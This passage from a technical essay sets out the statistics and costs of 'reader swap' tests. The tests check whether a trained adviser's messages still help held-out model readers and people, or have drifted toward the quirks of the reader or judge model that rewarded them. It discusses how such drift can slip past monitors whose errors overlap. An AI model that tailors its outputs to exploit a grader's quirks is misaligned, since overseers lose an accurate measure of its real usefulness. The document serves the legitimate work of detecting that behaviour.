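A model can also take part in training as a judge, without reading any messages. In another review-writing task, Asawa and colleagues rewarded their adviser when GPT-5 mini judged that the review suited the user's reading level. GPT-5 mini is therefore not a held-out reader for that adviser. It also shouldn't be the only judge in the test, since the reviews may have adapted to the way it judges.

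Panels also become less reliable with repeated use. If a team retrains after every alarm and tests again with the same readers, it will eventually get a module that passes, even if the drift remains. The reserve reader guards against this, but only the first time the team uses it.

### How many items

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two models' scores. A reader swap compares two gains, each the difference between two scores, so the version below has four groups of scores instead of two:

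n = (z₁ + z₂)² × V / δ²

Here n is the number of items in each group, δ is the smallest difference in gains worth detecting, and V is the sum of the variances of the four groups. The usual choices are a 5% significance level, which limits alarms caused by chance, and 80% power, which means detecting a true difference of δ four times out of five. These choices give z₁ = 1.96 and z₂ = 0.84.

An item scored as right or wrong has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the proportion correct. With scores near 75%, the variance is 0.1875, so V is 0.75. Detecting a 10-point difference then takes 2.80² × 0.75 / 0.10², or about 590 items per group.

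Using the same items in all four groups lowers the number. If the scores on an item have a correlation of r between any two groups, V becomes 4p(1 − p)(1 − r). A correlation of 0.5 halves the requirement. (Miller's example for two models has the same correlation and reports a saving of one third, but his figures actually give one half.)

| Items | Number per group | Detectable difference in gains |
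|---|---|---|
| Separate for each group | 590 | 10 points |
| Separate for each group | 400 | 12 points |
| Separate for each group | 150 | 20 points |
| Same for all groups, r = 0.5 | 295 | 10 points |
| Same for all groups, r = 0.5 | 25 | 34 points |

Most of the saving comes from giving each reader the same questions with both modules' messages. A reader tends to get the same questions right both times, so subtracting one score from the other removes the variation they share.

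The last row matches the tax test of Asawa and colleagues. That test had 25 problems, far too few to detect the 6.4-point difference between the two readers' gains, though repeated attempts at the same problems would help somewhat. Their tests were designed to show that advice helps a new reader, which takes fewer problems than showing that it helps one reader less than another.

Having each reader answer every item several times also reduces the noise. In an example by Miller, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. More repeats can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. In a swap, the module should write a new message for each repeat, and both readers should receive that message.

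Related test items give less information than unrelated ones. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping made the standard error, a measure of sampling uncertainty, about three times as large. The review test of Asawa and colleagues is also grouped, with ten prompts for each of five users. If the adviser is wrong about what one user, Matei, likes, all ten of his reviews will be worse, so adding users would improve the test more than adding prompts for the same five.

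The transfer ratio is even noisier. If both readers truly gain 20 points and each group has 400 separate items, the true ratio is 1, but the middle 95% of measured ratios would run from about 0.65 to 1.55. With a pass mark of 0.8, the test would fail about 15% of these modules by chance and correctly fail about 85% of modules with a true ratio of 0.6. A tester should calculate both rates before choosing a pass mark.

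### Several readers and checkpoints

Each extra reader adds another chance of a false alarm. With five independent readers, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one alarm when nothing is wrong is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Testing the same five readers at four checkpoints makes 20 tests and raises the chance to 64%.

Real panels should do slightly better than this, because every comparison uses the same original reader. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated all six comparisons among four equally good models. At least one comparison was significant in 19% of runs, compared with the 26% expected from six independent tests.

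The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of five readers is tested at 1%. Detecting a 10-point difference then takes about 880 items per group instead of 590, or 438 instead of 295 if the groups share items.

Holm's method gives the same protection against false alarms and misses less drift. The tester ranks the p-values, which measure how surprising each result would be if nothing were wrong, from smallest to largest. The tester then compares the smallest with 0.01, the next with 0.0125, the next with 0.0167, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. If the five p-values are 0.004, 0.012, 0.020, 0.2 and 0.6, Bonferroni's correction leaves one alarm and Holm's leaves two.

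*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python library that does these calculations from a table of scores for each item and can account for related items. For a swap, the tester would enter each reader's gain on each item as the score. Chandrahas used the library to compare nine models' published scores on a test of 14,042 questions. Of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking, three gaps of 0.8 to 1.3 points were not significant after Holm's correction.

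Correcting for every checkpoint as well would make the test very weak. It is more practical to repeat a comparison on new items after an alarm at a checkpoint, and to apply the correction only to the final test.

### What an alarm means

At a 5% significance level, more than 5% of sound modules will probably cause an alarm, because the test allows for chance but not for harmless differences between readers, such as a lack of headroom or legitimate tailoring.

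Suppose 100 of 1,000 modules have drifted, and the swap flags 80% of those and 20% of the other 900. That makes 80 correct flags and 180 false ones, so a flagged module has only a 31% chance of having drifted.

Suppose the tester follows each alarm with a second test that also catches 80% of drifted modules but has a false alarm rate of 10%. If the two tests' errors are independent, the second test confirms 64 of the 80 correct alarms and 18 of the 180 false ones. The chance of drift after both alarms is 64/82, or 78%.

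If the tests are not independent, the second alarm is weaker evidence of drift. Suppose the held-out reader in the swap was too weak to use the advice, and the follow-up uses another weak model. The follow-up could have the same overall error rates as before but confirm 72 of the correct alarms and 72 of the false ones.

| Alarms | Drifted modules (of 100) | Sound modules (of 900) | Chance of drift |
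|---|---|---|---|
| Swap alone | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Swap and follow-up, independent errors | 64 | 18 | 78% |
| Swap and follow-up, overlapping errors | 72 | 72 | 50% |

The follow-up should therefore be a test that fails for different reasons, such as one with qualified people or one that gives the original reader rewritten messages.

In the same example, 740 modules pass the swap, and 20 of them (2.7%) have drifted. If people then test 100 of the passes with the follow-up's error rates, they should raise about two correct alarms and ten false ones. These alarms would be weak evidence about individual modules, and the total of 12 would barely differ from the 10 expected if none of the 100 had drifted. But if 30 of them had drifted, there would be about 31 alarms. Testing a random sample of passes can therefore reveal that model readers are missing a lot of drift, though it won't find every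 case.

To replace the invented rates with measured ones, a tester can create messages with known faults, for example by inflating every number in a way that suits the original reader, and count how often the swap catches them. Running human-written messages through the same test estimates the false alarm rate.

### Model calls and prices

Asawa and colleagues estimate that training an adviser on 200 examples, with 20 passes through the data and eight pieces of advice per example, takes 32,000 calls to the reader. They estimate that these calls would cost thousands of dollars with a leading model as the reader, so they trained with cheaper models.

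The costs below assume that each call uses 2,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, including any reasoning. Prices are from Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Pricing* in autumn 2026.

| Reader | Input / output price per million tokens | Cost per call |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $0.12 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $0.096 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.024 |
| GPT-4o mini | $0.15 / $0.60 | $0.0015 |
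| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.0012 |

Suppose GPT-4o mini is the original reader. A single swap tests GPT-4o mini and Claude Fable 5.2 on 295 items, with messages from the untrained module, the trained module and a person. A full panel adds GPT-6 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and two small open models, which are assumed here to cost the same as Haiku. The panel uses 438 items to allow for the five comparisons. Fable is the reserve reader, so monitoring uses only the other five models, with 100 items before training and at each of four checkpoints.

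| Work | Calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Single swap | 1,770 | $86 |
| Full panel, final test and baselines | 7,884 | $164 |
| Full panel, monitoring | 2,500 | $15 |
| Training with GPT-4o mini as reader | 32,000 | $48 |
| Training with Claude Fable 5.2 as reader | 32,000 | $3,072 |

The panel needs about a third as many calls as training. It costs 6% as much as the reader calls when training with Fable, but nearly four times as much as the reader calls when training with GPT-4o mini. These training costs exclude the adviser's own computing, for which Asawa and colleagues used eight H100 GPUs.

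Longer tasks cost more because they need more calls to the reader. The tax adviser needs two calls per problem because it comments on a first attempt. A software repair takes Gemini 3 Pro about 26 calls, one per step, even with advice.

Both companies charge half price for batches of requests that don't need an immediate answer. For some newer models, OpenAI takes 30% off if the customer can wait up to two hours and 40% off if they can wait up to eight. Neither delay matters much for a test at the end of training.

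### Human hours

Writing the control messages can easily cost more than all the model calls. At five minutes each, 438 messages take 36.5 hours, or about $900 at an assumed wage of $25 an hour. A random third of the items takes about 12 hours and is a large enough sample to detect a 10-point gain from the human-written messages in a single reader.

A test with people needs fewer answers than the formula for equal groups suggests, because the original reader's answers cost little. If the tester measures that reader's gain on 4,000 items, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 320 answers from people per group instead of 590. With three sources of messages, the total is 960 answers. The times below come from the studies by Kirchner and colleagues and Wen and colleagues, and the wage is again an assumption.

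| Time per answer | Example | Hours for 960 answers | Cost at $25 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | Checking a school mathematics solution | 12 | $300 |
| 3 minutes | Judging an answer about a long story | 48 | $1,200 |
| 10 minutes | Judging a program | 160 | $4,000 |

Specialists at $100 an hour would bring the cost of the last of these to $16,000. After an alarm, though, the tester may be looking for a large loss, and it takes only about 75 answers per group to detect a 20-point difference. Much smaller groups are risky. Lazaridou and colleagues checked their picture game with 50 rounds per condition before the main experiment, and people given a random human caption chose correctly 81% of the time. The margin of error on that figure is about 11 points either way.

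No human reader should see the same item twice, since they would remember the earlier message. Collecting a few answers from each of many people is also better than collecting many answers from a few, because one person's answers are related, as are answers to questions about the same passage. Recruiting that many qualified people may take weeks, while the model readers can finish overnight.

### What a full panel adds

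In this example, the full panel costs only about twice as much as the single swap, because most of the money in both goes on Fable. The extra $93 adds little precision. Even if the five held-out readers were fully independent, averaging their gains would reduce the variance of the comparison by only 40%, since the original reader's gain is still a single measurement. Adding items would improve precision for less money.

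The panel is more useful for explaining a loss. If the messages work with GPT-6 Sol but fail with every other family, they probably depend on something that OpenAI's models share. If they fail only with the small open models, that suggests those models can't use the advice, and the human-written messages can confirm this. A single low ratio wouldn't distinguish between these explanations.

A unanimous pass from the panel deserves less confidence than it would if the readers made independent errors. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all have been wrong together. The first five judges provided 90% of the independent information that all nine did.

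A team with little money should start with one capable reader from another model family and a set of human-written messages. If it can afford more, a small test with people is probably better than a fourth or fifth model, because people are the least likely to share the original reader's quirks.
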